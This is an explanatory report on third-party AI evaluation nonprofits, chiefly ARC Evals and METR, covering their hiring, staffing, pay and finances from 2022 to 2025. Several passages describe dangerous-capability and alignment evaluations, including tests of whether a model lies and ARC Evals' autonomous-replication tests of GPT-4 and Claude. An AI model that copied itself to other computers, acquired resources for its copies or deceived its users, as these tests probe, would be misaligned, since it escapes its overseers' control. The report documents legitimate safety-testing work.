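# Third-party AI evaluation nonprofits as employers of safety researchers, 2022–2025

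## What third-party evaluators are and where safety researchers worked in 2022

Third-party AI evaluators are organisations that test AI models but are not part of the companies that built them or of a government. Several are nonprofits, and between 2022 and 2025 these became a new kind of employer for people working on AI safety, the field that tries to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. The two main ones are Apollo Research and METR, which began in 2022 as ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Transluce, Palisade Research, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the much older research institute RAND do related work.

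The growth of third-party evaluators raised the question of whether they would draw people away from other safety research. AI safety was a very small field in 2022, and much of its technical staff did alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. An evaluator that hires from this group may leave fewer people doing alignment research, but hiring a web developer or a virologist may bring in someone who would never otherwise have worked on AI safety.

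### What an evaluation is

An evaluation, or eval, is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Apollo Research's *A starter guide for Evals* defines the term more broadly, as "the systematic measurement of properties in AI systems". That definition covers both tests of coding ability and tests of whether a model lies to its user.

Safety researchers mostly care about a narrower class of evaluations. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes dangerous capability evaluations, which measure whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, from alignment evaluations, which measure whether it is inclined to. The dangerous capabilities it lists include cyber-attack, deception, political strategy, help with acquiring weapons, and "self-proliferation", meaning that a model copies itself to other computers and keeps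 itself running there. The paper also proposes a rule of thumb for treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming someone misuses it or its goals have gone wrong. Under that rule, a capability test is worth running even when nobody can yet measure the model's inclinations.

SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, for example, covers laboratory work with human pathogens, including how to isolate a virus, alter it genetically, grow tissue cultures, and find out why an experiment failed. Expert biologists answered subsets of the questions in their own specialities, and SecureBio reports that a score of 31% beats the median expert. An evaluator then gives the questions to a model and compares the scores. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the model Beam answered 61% exactly right, the highest score among 13 models. That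 is nearly double the experts' mark, but it is a measure of knowledge. The same report cautions that a sister test, the Virology Capabilities Test, does not measure whether a model could carry out biological misuse from beginning to end, and the same surely applies to this test.

A fixed set of questions like this one is a benchmark. Evaluators also do red-teaming, in which a person or program tries one approach after another until the model shows a particular behaviour or the tester gives up. Apollo Research points out that red-teaming can establish that a behaviour exists but gives little evidence of how often it would occur in ordinary use.

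According to the same guide, evaluations do not make a model safer on their own but inform decisions, much as testing does in a pandemic. This is the main reason for separating evaluation from alignment research, although the boundary is partly a convention. Interpretability, the study of how a model works inside, is usually considered alignment research, but Apollo expects evaluators to use interpretability tools one day. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) counts safety evaluations as one category of technical safety research. On that broader view, a researcher who moves from interpretability to evaluation has only changed speciality. The worry about losing researchers makes sense only to someone who thinks the two kinds of work do different things and cannot replace each other.

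### What makes an evaluator third-party

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) classifies testers by their relationship to the developer. A first party is a developer testing its own model, a second party is a contractor testing the model on the developer's behalf, and a third party is independent, by which the report means that it has no commercial or contractual ties to the developer.

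Few evaluators fully meet that standard. The models that matter most are often not yet public, so evaluators need access from the company, which usually wants an agreement first. *FLARE-AI* (2026) treats independence as a spectrum, partly for this reason. METR is near the independent end. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. But it uses a significant quantity of free tokens (the units in which companies meter model use) supplied by those same companies.

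A third-party evaluator is therefore better defined more loosely, as an organisation that is part of neither the developer nor a government. METR and Apollo Research qualify even when they work under an access agreement. The UK's AI Security Institute also tests models before release, but it does not qualify because it is part of a government.

The looser definition does not solve the problem of developers' influence over evaluations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers typically grant non-public access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Six of its authors worked at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, so they know these arrangements first-hand but also have an interest in wider access. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI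 promised to embed independent evaluators inside their companies with employee-like privileges, though *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) reports that tensions over publishing findings had already appeared.

All this came after the period when the first evaluators were hiring. In May 2023, Shevlane and colleagues cited ARC Evals as an example of outside auditing and still described the wider ecosystem of auditors as under-developed.

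### The jobs open to a safety researcher in early 2022

Before then, someone who wanted to work on technical AI safety had roughly four options: a team at a frontier developer, one of a few nonprofits, a university group, or independent work on a grant.

The developers were OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and their safety teams mostly ran experiments on language models and other machine-learning systems. Among the nonprofits, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded in 2000, was known for mathematical and conceptual work. Redwood Research ran experiments, and ARC worked on theory. University groups formed around particular professors or centres, such as the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley.

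Where safety researchers could work depended heavily on the kind of research they did. Charlie Rogers-Smith's 2022 guide, *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, listed academia, DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research as the usual places for people who lead experimental projects. For people who wanted to contribute to theoretical work without leading it, he knew of only one employer, ARC, as of May 2022. The field was also poorly documented. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, a survey that one of its two authors mostly wrote during a training programme that year, began with the complaint that there was no good account of who was doing what.

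In 2022, Stephen McAleese tried to count the people working on technical AI safety. He listed the organisations in the field and estimated how many researchers each had. He used staff pages where they existed. Otherwise he asked people who worked there, then counted authors on safety publications, and used LinkedIn as a last resort. He counted in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people working half time count as one. To find researchers outside these organisations, he looked up each author from about six months of posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research.

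His total was 277, which he rounded to 300. The table groups his entries by kind of employer; the subtotals are sums of his figures.

| Where they worked | Technical FTEs, 2022 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI (20), DeepMind (20), Anthropic (15) | 55 |
| University groups, including the Center for Human-Compatible AI (25) | 68 |
| Redwood Research (12), MIRI (10), ARC (2) | 24 |
| Other small organisations and start-ups | 50 |
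| Independent researchers, students and trainees | 80 |

The biggest group, people with no settled employer in the field, included grant recipients, participants in training programmes, and students writing theses on AI safety. One of McAleese's examples was Marius Hobbhahn, who went on to lead Apollo Research. The table does not quite describe the beginning of 2022, because six of the small organisations, with a total of 40 FTEs, were founded during the year. No organisation in the table had testing other people's models as its main business.

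McAleese gave a range of 99 to 558 around his estimate of 277. He added up the lowest plausible figure for every organisation and then the highest, which exaggerates the uncertainty unless all his guesses were wrong in the same direction. But the individual guesses were uncertain, and after readers objected he cut his figure for MIRI from 15 to 10 and for the Berkeley centre from 30 to 25. He also defined AI safety by its purpose, reducing existential risk from advanced AI, so his count covers more than alignment research strictly defined. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay that cites an estimate of 300, calls that figure plausible "if we're counting generously" and puts OpenAI's scalable alignment team at about seven people. McAleese made a larger dataset in 2025. The rough size is enough to judge the evaluators' effect, because an employer that hired 15 people from a field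 of about 300 would have taken one in twenty.

### What evaluators need their staff to do

An evaluator needs engineers first of all. METR's *Engineering Lead*, a job advertisement from around the time ARC Evals became METR, describes its central equipment as a platform that runs a hundred AI agents in parallel, each attempting a task in its own isolated virtual machine. (An agent is a model with software that lets it take actions, such as running commands, over many steps.) The job called for strong technical design and clear, correct code, with machine-learning experience listed only among the "nice to haves". The salary was about $250,000 to $400,000.

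Evaluators also have to design the tasks. In *Bounty*, a call for outside contributions, METR asked for each task as a small software package that sets up the machine, specifies what the agent is allowed to access (for example, no internet or full internet), defines several variants and, if possible, scores the result automatically. The ideal task would take a human professional at least six hours, and METR wanted some that would take more than twenty. Junior staff did much of this work. *METR is hiring* advertised jobs for research assistants who would design and implement tasks, try out agent designs and review the agents' performance. It noted that many research assistants from earlier that year had since become full-time researchers.

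To measure how long a task takes a person, evaluators use human baselines, which are attempts by skilled people at the same task under the same conditions. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR used professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They worked in the same environment as the AI agents, while software recorded their screens and voices to prevent cheating, and they earned bonuses for finishing and for finishing faster than others. METR kept 286 successful attempts out of roughly 460 and took the geometric mean of the times for each task, so a task that took one person one hour and another four hours counted as two hours long. In *Contractor Software Engineers*, METR offered such people $100 an hour plus bonuses, judged them by a sample task and required no credentials. One of the 2025 paper's authors, commenting on *Notes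 on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, said the baselining cost over $150,000.

Tests outside computing also need domain experts. For example, virologists wrote and reviewed the questions in SecureBio's virology test.

The overlap with alignment research is large where that research is experimental. 80,000 Hours' career review *AI safety technical research* said that strong software engineers could apply for supporting roles in experimental alignment work straight away, even without a background in machine learning, so METR and an alignment team at a frontier developer could easily have wanted the same engineer. Research scientists' skills overlap too. Apollo Research lists prompting, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), experimental design and looking for rival explanations as useful to an evaluator, and experimental alignment researchers use all of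 these. The overlap is smaller for theoretical alignment research, which rests on mathematics and conceptual argument, and there is almost none for virologists and paid baseliners.

Apollo also claimed that newcomers could contribute to evaluation sooner than to many other fields, because evaluation requires less background knowledge. As an employer in the field, Apollo had reason to be encouraging, but METR's advertisements support the claim for engineering work.

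### Three questions about one hire

People often conflate three questions when they argue about whether evaluators left alignment research with fewer researchers: what job each researcher held before, what they would have done if the evaluator had not hired them, and whether somebody else filled the position they left or turned down.

Displacement is the hiring of someone who would otherwise have done alignment research. A new entrant is a hire who would not otherwise have worked on AI safety. Many hires could be neither. For example, someone who would otherwise have joined an evaluation team inside OpenAI would still have worked on AI safety, but not on alignment research.

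Mira, an invented engineer, leaves a payments company to build test infrastructure for an evaluator. Her previous job had nothing to do with AI, so her CV makes her look like a new entrant. But she also had an offer from an interpretability team and would have accepted it a week later, so by the second question she is a case of displacement. The interpretability team instead hires the next candidate on its list, a physicist who is nearly as good and would otherwise have gone into finance. By the third question, alignment research has lost only the small difference between Mira and the physicist. If the physicist had come from another alignment group, that group would have had the vacancy instead.

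How often places get filled is unclear. *AGI safety career advice* describes alignment as short of mentors, though it gives no figures. If so, there are fewer junior places than people who want them, and a junior researcher who goes elsewhere is fairly easy to replace. Losing a senior researcher is a greater loss, because the people she would have trained may also lose their chance to enter the field.

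The three questions also require different sources. A reader can answer the first from a staff page or a CV. Only Mira can answer the second, and she may be guessing about her own plans. Answering the third would require asking the team she turned down.

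## ARC Evals, 2022–2023: an evaluation team inside an alignment research organisation

ARC Evals, the first of the new evaluators, began inside a very small theory group. Paul Christiano founded ARC in 2021 as a nonprofit for alignment research, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site that many people in the field use. ARC's first report set out the problem of "eliciting latent knowledge", or how to draw out information stored in a model even when people cannot check the answer. ARC spent $153,352 in 2021, according to Grantable's record of its tax filing, and McAleese counted only two technical staff there in 2022.

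Beth Barnes started the evaluation project at ARC in 2022, after leaving OpenAI. She had worked on debate, an alignment method in which AI systems argue opposing sides of a question in front of a human judge. Her earlier jobs at OpenAI and DeepMind had also included evaluating advanced models, according to *34*, an interview with her on the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2024).

Barnes reported to Christiano and also took advice from Holden Karnofsky, who sat on ARC's board until April 2023. Karnofsky was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work that also funded ARC. He is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, whose models the team later tested. The project was loosely independent of the AI companies, but its leaders had close personal ties to them.

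Barnes wanted the project to produce measurements on which AI companies could base commitments, a different purpose from that of ARC's theory work. A company might promise, for example, that after reaching some level of capability it would not train a larger model until it had reached a matching level of alignment. She also planned to test alignment itself later. ARC Evals argued on its early home page that safety standards built on such tests could increase companies' incentives to do alignment research. If that is right, a researcher who moves to evaluation may indirectly create more alignment work elsewhere, though this depends on companies adopting the standards and keeping to them.

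### Testing GPT-4 and Claude

The team's first tests concerned autonomous replication. The concept is close to "self-proliferation" on Shevlane and colleagues' list, but ARC Evals' definition also required the AI to obtain the money and computing power for its copies.

Nobody could safely let a model attempt all of that, so the team tested smaller steps. A researcher gave the model a task and a set of tools, such as a browser and the ability to run code on a remote server. One task was to install the best available open-source language model on the server. The model proposed an action, and if the action was safe and legal, the researcher carried it out and gave the model the result. If the action could cause harm, the researcher simulated the result instead. For instance, when the model sent an email, the team intercepted it and a researcher wrote the reply. The team then looked for places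 where the model got stuck and tried small changes to the instructions.

Barnes told Filan that the team began with a story of how a catastrophe might happen, worked out what a model would have to do in it, and turned those activities into repeatable tasks. Each step makes the test less realistic. A task cannot involve real criminals, for example, and a test that takes weeks is too expensive to repeat often. Barnes still preferred this approach to ordinary benchmarks because a test that predicts human performance may not predict a model's. She said, for example, that a medical exam predicts a person's ability as a doctor much better than a model's.

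The team tested GPT-4 before OpenAI released it, and also tested Anthropic's Claude. It published an account of both evaluations on 17 March 2023, according to METR's *Research* page. ARC Evals concluded from its early work that even the most capable public models seemed unable to take fairly basic steps towards autonomous replication. It warned that its methods were not yet robust, partly because it had not fine-tuned the models to correct their weaknesses. A model that failed might therefore have succeeded with more preparation.

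Later experience somewhat supported the GPT-4 result. Before the release, the team had forecast how quickly the public would get GPT-4 to do things the testers had thought it could not do. Barnes told Filan that this happened less than the team expected. But she did not think anyone had a systematic way to rule out an undiscovered technique that would make a model much more capable.

In 2024 METR published a statement correcting people who had taken these tests for audits. METR described the work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots of what an audit might involve, or as research collaborations. The team had worked under non-disclosure agreements and had no right or duty to report its findings outside the companies. There was no formal expectation that the results would affect release decisions, and the team had too little access for a proper evaluation. This fits the description ARC gave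 the tax authorities at the time, "exploratory pre-deployment testing", which Cause IQ's *Alignment Research Center* reproduces.

Donors paid for the first jobs at ARC Evals, hoping that companies and governments would later want the method the team was developing. The jobs did not depend on fees or on any requirement for outside testing. ARC reported no income from services in 2022 or 2023.

In a late-2023 job advertisement, *Generalist Software Engineer, Web Dev and ML focus*, ARC Evals described its influence on AI companies. It said that companies had pledged at the White House to test for self-replication, and that Anthropic had credited it with helping to inspire the Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of commitments tied to model capabilities. It also claimed that several leading companies were building their own evaluation teams because of its work. Job advertisements tend to make favourable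 claims, but if this one is accurate, ARC Evals also helped to create jobs at companies that would compete with it for staff.

### The first staff

The best evidence on the team's size comes from ARC's Form 990s, the public returns that US nonprofits file each year. In its return for 2022, which Intellispect reproduces in part, ARC reported hiring six people for the evaluation project to do machine-learning research, software engineering and data generation. ARC had eight employees in all. The evaluation team therefore had about six or seven people at the end of the year, depending on whether ARC counted Barnes among the six.

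Two remote contractors also worked full time, and a few more part time, generating data by working with the models. Over the summer the team had a web development intern and three fellows from SERI MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. The fellows are the clearest early sign of overlap with alignment research, since they had chosen to train for that field, though a summer placement does not show where they would have worked afterwards.

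ARC's returns do not record where its employees had worked before, so we cannot assume that the first six hires had backgrounds like Barnes's. The job advertisements give a better idea of whom the team wanted. In autumn 2022 it was looking for one researcher and one web developer. The developer would improve an interface in which a model suggested several next actions and either a person or the model chose one. Contractors could add their own suggestions and rate the model's. The model could also pass parts of a task to copies of itself, and the interface had to show the resulting tree of tasks so that researchers could see where the model struggled.

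A year later, ARC Evals was still looking for much the same kind of developer. It required strong coding, good communication and a willingness to do whatever the project needed. Machine-learning skills and the ability to think about alignment were helpful but not required. ARC Evals warned applicants that most of the coding would be fairly straightforward, that the team might have to discard much of its work, and that Barnes had little management experience. An ordinary software engineer could have met these requirements. The researcher's job, which involved identifying dangerous behaviours and designing ways to test for them, was closer to experimental alignment work.

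The team grew quickly in 2023, but its size is uncertain. ARC reported 28 employees in its return for that year, which Siviq reproduces. This figure counts everyone employed at any time during the year. It also includes the theory team, which hired two people and hosted five visiting researchers. Subtracting the treasurer and three to nine theorists, depending on how many visitors were on the payroll, leaves 18 to 24 people in evaluation or supporting roles. The team was probably smaller on 31 December.

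ARC spent $1.09 million on research contractors in 2023, compared with $3.48 million on pay and benefits for employees. It reported 24 people doing technical contract work outside North America, who were paid about $12,000 each on average, so most of them must have worked only occasionally. ARC also spent $190,897 on recruitment.

ARC does not appear to have paid more for evaluation work than for theory. On the evaluation side, Barnes received $230,565 in 2023, while Luke Miles and Hjalmar Wijk, both members of technical staff, received $209,289 and $199,752. On the theory side, Mark Xu received $226,837 and Jacob Hilton $304,232.

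### What ARC supplied and how the team left

Because the team started inside ARC, Barnes could hire staff without first founding an organisation. ARC was already a charity that could employ people, receive donations, and sponsor skilled-worker visas without entering the annual lottery that most US companies face. The team had desks in Constellation, a shared office in Berkeley for organisations with similar concerns, and advice from Christiano, who was already well known in alignment research.

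ARC also supplied donors, some who supported its work in general and others who wanted to fund evaluation specifically. Its reputation probably helped win the AI companies' cooperation too, although there is no way to tell how much of that cooperation came from Barnes's own contacts instead.

ARC Evals was largely separate from the rest of ARC from the start, and its place within the organisation was mostly administrative. By 2023 it was much bigger than ARC's small theory group. ARC reported in its return that evaluation had become the majority of its expenses and that the project would form a separate legal body in 2024, but did not say there that growth was the reason for the split.

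The separation took about eight months. METR's *Updates* page dates the announcement of the plan to 19 September 2023. On 4 December the team took the name METR and announced that its incubation at ARC was ending, but its employer did not change at that point. ARC said on a later fundraising page, *Donate to METR (formerly ARC Evaluations)*, that it still housed the team. It expected to spend the donations on METR, but they were legally unrestricted gifts to ARC, and only donors giving more than $10,000 could ask for a restriction.

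ARC completed the separation in May 2024, according to its return for that year, also on Siviq. The staff moved from ARC's payroll to METR's. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, a summary of METR's first return, lists Barnes, Wijk and four colleagues as receiving part of their 2024 pay from a related organisation. ARC had already hired these people, so a count of new jobs in 2024 should leave them out.

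### ARC's money and the evaluation team's share

The evaluation project changed the scale of ARC's finances. The table combines figures from the returns on Intellispect and Siviq. The 2024 figures include the evaluation team until May.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $4.47 million | $10.04 million | $5.22 million |
| Spending | $1.43 million | $6.27 million | $9.05 million |
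| Employee pay, benefits and payroll taxes | $0.72 million | $3.48 million | $3.06 million |
| Information technology | $0.02 million | $0.64 million | $0.11 million |
| People employed during the year | 8 | 28 | 38 |

Very little of ARC's 2022 spending can have gone to evaluators' wages. ARC paid $671,392 in salaries that year, of which Xu received $365,792. The remaining $306,000 or so covered everyone else, including the theory team's three summer interns.

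According to its 2023 return, ARC spent $5.10 million on its programmes, of which $938,180 went to theory. The only other programme described in the return was evaluation, which must therefore have received about $4.16 million, or four-fifths of the total. These figures exclude the cost of ARC's general administration, which served both teams.

Donations are harder to divide between ARC's two teams. Two grants, totalling about $3.25 million, were explicitly for the evaluation team. Cause IQ lists $1,846,000 from Founders Pledge, and the Future of Life Institute's grant page, *Alignment Research Center* (2023), lists a recommended grant of $1,401,000. Cause IQ also lists $1.5 million from Effective Ventures for general support, which ARC could have spent on either team.

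Open Philanthropy made two general support grants to ARC, one of $265,000 in March 2022 and one of $1.25 million over two years in November 2022. When it described the larger grant, it mentioned ARC's research on aligning AI but not evaluation. But ARC could choose how to spend general support, so neither grant can be assigned to the evaluators or to the theorists.

A second sum of $1.25 million came from the foundation of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. ARC decided that this money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, and promised in *Funding from FTX* (2022) to set it aside and return it. ARC said the decision was fairly easy because it had spent little of the grant and other donors were willing to fill the gap. It recorded the $1.25 million as a liability at the end of 2022 and had removed that liability from its accounts by the end of 2023.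 In 2024 it announced that it had returned the grant, less legal and administrative costs, to the bankruptcy estate. The FTX money therefore paid for almost none of the evaluation team's growth.

When METR became independent, ARC transferred $4.55 million to it. Siviq's copy of the return lists $4,477,169 of this as a grant for the "program spin-off". The other $76,766 equals the book value of equipment that left ARC's accounts that year, so METR apparently received that equipment.

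The transfer and the 2023 evaluation spending total $8.7 million, more than two and a half times the $3.25 million that the two named donors had reserved for the team. Other donors may have attached conditions that do not appear in public records, but some of the difference probably came from general donations to an organisation whose stated mission was alignment. ARC could in principle have spent that money on theory.

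### The effect on ARC's theory work

ARC's theory team does not seem to have lost researchers to evaluation. Xu, the longest-serving employee listed in ARC's returns, still had the title of researcher in 2024, after the evaluators had left. Hilton also stayed and became ARC's president that year. The two programmes needed different skills, and an engineer who could build a web interface was rarely a candidate for research on mathematical theories of estimation.

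The theory programme also grew while the evaluation team was at ARC. In 2022 it published *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*, a paper on how to make reasonable estimates without a complete proof, and took three summer interns. In 2023 it made its two hires, ran an international prize for a mathematical problem and began small experiments. In 2024 it hired three more full-time researchers, hosted about eight visitors and doubled its spending to $1.88 million. It might have grown faster if ARC had put all its recruiting effort into theory, but a shortage of money probably doesn't explain the difference. ARC finished 2023 with $7.1 million in net assets, and still had $3.3 million after the transfer to METR and another year of theory work.

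Christiano's time is a more plausible loss. He led the theory work and also managed Barnes. ARC had only about two theorists in 2022, so even one day a week of his time would have been a tenth of the theory team's capacity. No public record shows how he divided his week. ARC reported that he worked 60 hours a week in 2022 and 40 in 2023, unpaid in both years, but these figures cover all his work for ARC.

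In 2024 Christiano's reported hours fell to a quarter of an hour a week, for a seat on the board. The drop was far larger than the time he could plausibly have spent managing Barnes, and it came as the evaluators were leaving, so their project is unlikely to have caused it. He later returned as executive director, and ARC's staff page from that period lists him, Hilton and three others as full-time researchers.

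## METR as an independent employer since 2024

### The accounts for 2024

METR became an independent employer in 2024, when it took over its staff from ARC. It had income of $13.64 million that year and spent $8.23 million, according to ProPublica. Donations made up 99.7% of the income, and the other $36,120 came from investments. METR reported no programme service revenue, the category for fees a US nonprofit earns from its work, so it apparently sold no evaluations.

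About a third of METR's donations in 2024 came from ARC. METR's net assets at the end of the year exactly equaled its surplus for the year, so it must have started with nothing and counted ARC's transfer of $4.55 million as income. Other donors gave about $9.05 million. *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*, an entry in Impala's grant database, lists only three grants to METR for 2024, from ARC, Founders Pledge and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The median grant was $184,000, so the two smaller ones totaled at most about $368,000. Well over $8 million therefore came from donors the entry does not list.

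METR's and ARC's finances still overlapped at the end of the year. ARC's return, on Siviq, shows that METR owed ARC $490,179, which would be 43% of METR's liabilities.

METR's tax return does not include the team's spending while it was still part of ARC. ARC spent $6.64 million on evaluation in 2024, but $4.55 million of that was the transfer to METR, so running the programme until May cost about $2.09 million. GiveRadar, a charity-rating site that draws partly on ProPublica data, puts METR's own programme spending at $6.9 million. The combined total is about $9 million, more than double the roughly $4.16 million ARC spent on evaluation in 2023. These figures all exclude general administration.

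### Pay and other costs

METR spent $4.08 million on wages and its leaders' pay, almost exactly half of its total spending. Its return names eleven paid people, six of whom also have an amount listed in the column for pay from related organisations.

ARC's return lists Kyle Scott, an officer of both organisations, with $94,127 from ARC and $141,577 from a related organisation. METR's return has the same two figures the other way round, so the "related" column shows what ARC paid him. The same explanation fits the other five, who had also been working at ARC. The column does not mean that they received a second salary on top of a full year's pay from METR. The table leaves out small amounts for benefits.

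| | Role in METR's return | From METR | From ARC | Total for 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tao Lin | Technical staff | $184,335 | $84,127 | $268,462 |
| Chris Painter | Policy staff | $167,556 | $84,123 | $251,679 |
| Beth Barnes | CTO/CEO | $172,737 | $75,637 | $248,374 |
| Emma Abele | CEO/COO | $190,395 | $52,375 | $242,770 |
| Kyle Scott | Secretary and treasurer | $141,577 | $94,127 | $235,704 |
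| Hjalmar Wijk | Technical staff | $160,170 | $67,212 | $227,382 |

The people who moved in the split received modest pay rises. Barnes earned 8% more than in 2023 and Wijk 14% more. Lin, who had no management title, earned more than either of the people who led METR that year.

METR paid the six technical staff named in its return between $144,693 and $243,560. Four of them, Maksym Taran, Katharyn Garcia, Ben West and Harold Broadley, received no salary from ARC. They may have joined METR directly, or ARC may previously have paid them as contractors. The return does not give starting dates, so their salaries are hard to interpret. If Taran, the highest paid, started when the other staff transferred in May, $243,560 would be equivalent to about $365,000 a year, towards the top of the $250,000 to $400,000 METR advertised for an engineering lead. If Taran worked for METR all year, the salary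 was much more ordinary for the team.

The other half of METR's spending, $4.15 million, paid for everything except wages. Payroll taxes and staff benefits came to about a tenth of pay at ARC in 2024, and the same proportion at METR would be roughly $0.4 million. The best guide to the remaining $3.7 million is ARC's 2023 spending, most of which went to the evaluation team. Excluding employee costs, ARC spent $2.79 million that year, including $1.09 million on research contractors and $0.64 million on information technology. If METR divided its money the same way, it spent about $1.5 million on contractors, $0.9 million on information technology, and the rest on costs such as offices, recruitment and travel.

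That is only an estimate, but METR's programme spending gives a firmer lower limit. Even if METR counted all its wages as programme spending, at least $2.8 million of the $6.9 million must have gone on other programme costs, so the money did not go mostly on overheads. Much of what METR buys is work by people outside its staff and equipment to run its tests.

The accounts probably also understate the resources that METR used, because US charities leave donated services out of the income on their returns. ARC's audited accounts for 2024, for example, included $455,279 in donated services and facilities that were not on its return. METR's return may likewise omit the free model access that AI companies give METR.

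### The Audacious award and other donors

METR's first very large award came from the Audacious Project, a group of donors based at TED that funds a few large proposals each year. In October 2024 the project raised about $38 million for Canary, a collaboration between METR and RAND to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities. About $17 million of this was for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project*. METR planned to use the money to develop tests of how well AI systems can act autonomously, and to help companies and governments run them.

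The award was worth about twice what METR spent in 2024. METR cannot have counted all of it as income that year, because its donations from everyone other than ARC came to only about $9 million.

The Audacious Project's donors include the Gates Foundation, the Skoll Foundation and MacKenzie Scott, and none of them mainly funds AI safety. The other winners in 2024 included the Great Barrier Reef Foundation and a team of forensic anthropologists in Argentina. Money from such donors would probably not have gone to an alignment research group otherwise.

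A reader made a similar point on the EA Forum after Barnes appealed for donations in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*. The reader thought METR did great work, but saw the Audacious award as evidence that it could raise money outside the effective altruism movement, whose members fund much of AI safety. The reader therefore thought individual donors in the movement might do more good by giving to organisations with fewer other sources of funding. The post is undated, but the reader wrote that the award was made "last year", so the exchange must be from 2025.

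METR has since found a wide range of donors. Its supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, the UK's AI Security Institute, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which focuses on AI and other existential risks. Unlike in 2024, METR now earns a small part of its income by selling its expertise. It has a contract to advise the European AI Office, a public authority, on assessing the risk that people lose control of AI systems.

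### Rules on money from AI companies

METR has not taken money from AI companies, but its rules on donations from their employees have become stricter. In 2025 Barnes wrote that METR was open to donations from employees of frontier developers, provided they were not senior decision-makers and employees' gifts made up less than half of its funding. By 2026 METR had stopped accepting such gifts. METR's *Why donate?* rules out donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or "at the direction of" them. The second part would presumably cover an employee who asks a charitable fund to send the money.

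The new rule is simpler to apply, since METR no longer has to decide who is senior or track a percentage. It also costs METR potential donations, because employees of AI companies are among the people most likely to understand its work and be able to fund it.

Free model access remains the main exception to METR's financial independence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have provided access and tokens, which METR uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Barnes acknowledged in 2025 that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and gave this access as an example. Several companies were then providing it continuously, even when METR was not evaluating a particular model. A company that disliked METR's findings could stop providing free access without breaking any rule about donations, and METR would have to pay for the tokens or do less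 research.

METR's published rules do not mention investors in AI companies, so an investor in Anthropic could in principle give to METR without breaking them. In September 2026 the writer Kevin Bass claimed that METR depended on money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook whose foundation, Good Ventures, holds shares in Anthropic. Bass said the money reached METR through Good Ventures and the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* reported the claim without checking whether it was true. Coefficient Giving's chief executive replied that the shares had not literally gone to his organisation. The claim remains unproven, because METR's list of supporters does not include either organisation but is incomplete.

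### The jobs METR advertised in 2023 and 2024

METR advertised both senior engineering jobs and much more junior work around the time it separated from ARC. The junior work included a research assistant job that paid $108,000 a year and allowed remote work for people who mostly kept US west coast hours. Applications for it closed on 3 January 2024.

Research assistants designed tasks and agents, and spent much of their time reading transcripts of agents' attempts. They noted each mistake, looked for patterns, and recorded anything impressive an agent did. METR wanted people who understood modern machine learning, wrote scripts well and could patiently review large amounts of data by hand. It did not ask for a degree or experience in AI safety.

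METR chose people mainly by testing them. The application form had one required question, and promising candidates then did one to three work tests, the first of which often took less than an hour. METR paid for tests it expected to take two hours or more. Candidates also had one or two interviews and usually finished with a trial period of a few weeks. Someone from outside the field could therefore get the job by doing the work well, but needed enough free time for the trial.

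The job was also a way into research, as it had been for many of the 2023 assistants. METR said the arrangement had helped both sides decide whether to continue. It reduced the risk of hiring people without a research record. Some of METR's researchers therefore learned to do evaluations there and were not established safety researchers when they joined.

METR also wanted someone to recruit and manage skilled contractors. ARC's return for 2024 lists 82 people outside the United States who did technical contract work, 56 of them in Europe. They earned $356,622 altogether, an average of about $4,300 each, so few can have worked for long. Some may have worked for ARC's theory team, but most of them probably worked for the evaluation team, which had recently begun to pay outsiders to design tasks.

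The engineering team also grew in early 2024, and ARC credited this growth with the release of an open-source platform for running autonomy tests. In May, METR published a call for machine-learning engineers and researchers to work on a new project measuring how well AI systems can do AI research and development. Earlier, in 2022 and 2023, the team had looked for web developers and treated machine-learning skills as a bonus. Designing and checking AI research tasks requires knowing how to train models and run experiments, skills that experimental alignment teams also want.

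### Changes at the top

In April 2024, shortly before the staff changed payrolls, Abele moved from president to executive director and Barnes became head of research. The arrangement gave Barnes more time for technical work.

Abele apparently did not remain chief executive for long. METR's tax return for 2024 gives Abele's title as "CEO/COO" and Barnes's as "CTO/CEO", which suggests that Barnes took over again as chief executive and Abele became chief operating officer. The return also lists a second chief operating officer, Rajiv Dattani, whom METR paid $230,384. Barnes was chief executive in 2026, and Painter, a member of the policy staff in 2024, was president.

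### How many people METR employed

METR probably grew quickly until early 2024 and much more slowly afterwards. ARC employed 38 people at some point in 2024, including the evaluators, who were on its staff until May. Five of the 38 were theorists, and up to eight more may have been visiting researchers, which leaves 25 to 33 people in evaluation or supporting roles.

Two years later METR was about the same size. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, a reprint of a New York Times profile from April 2026, describes it as a nonprofit of 30 people. Business Insider later reported around 35 employees, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* (2026).

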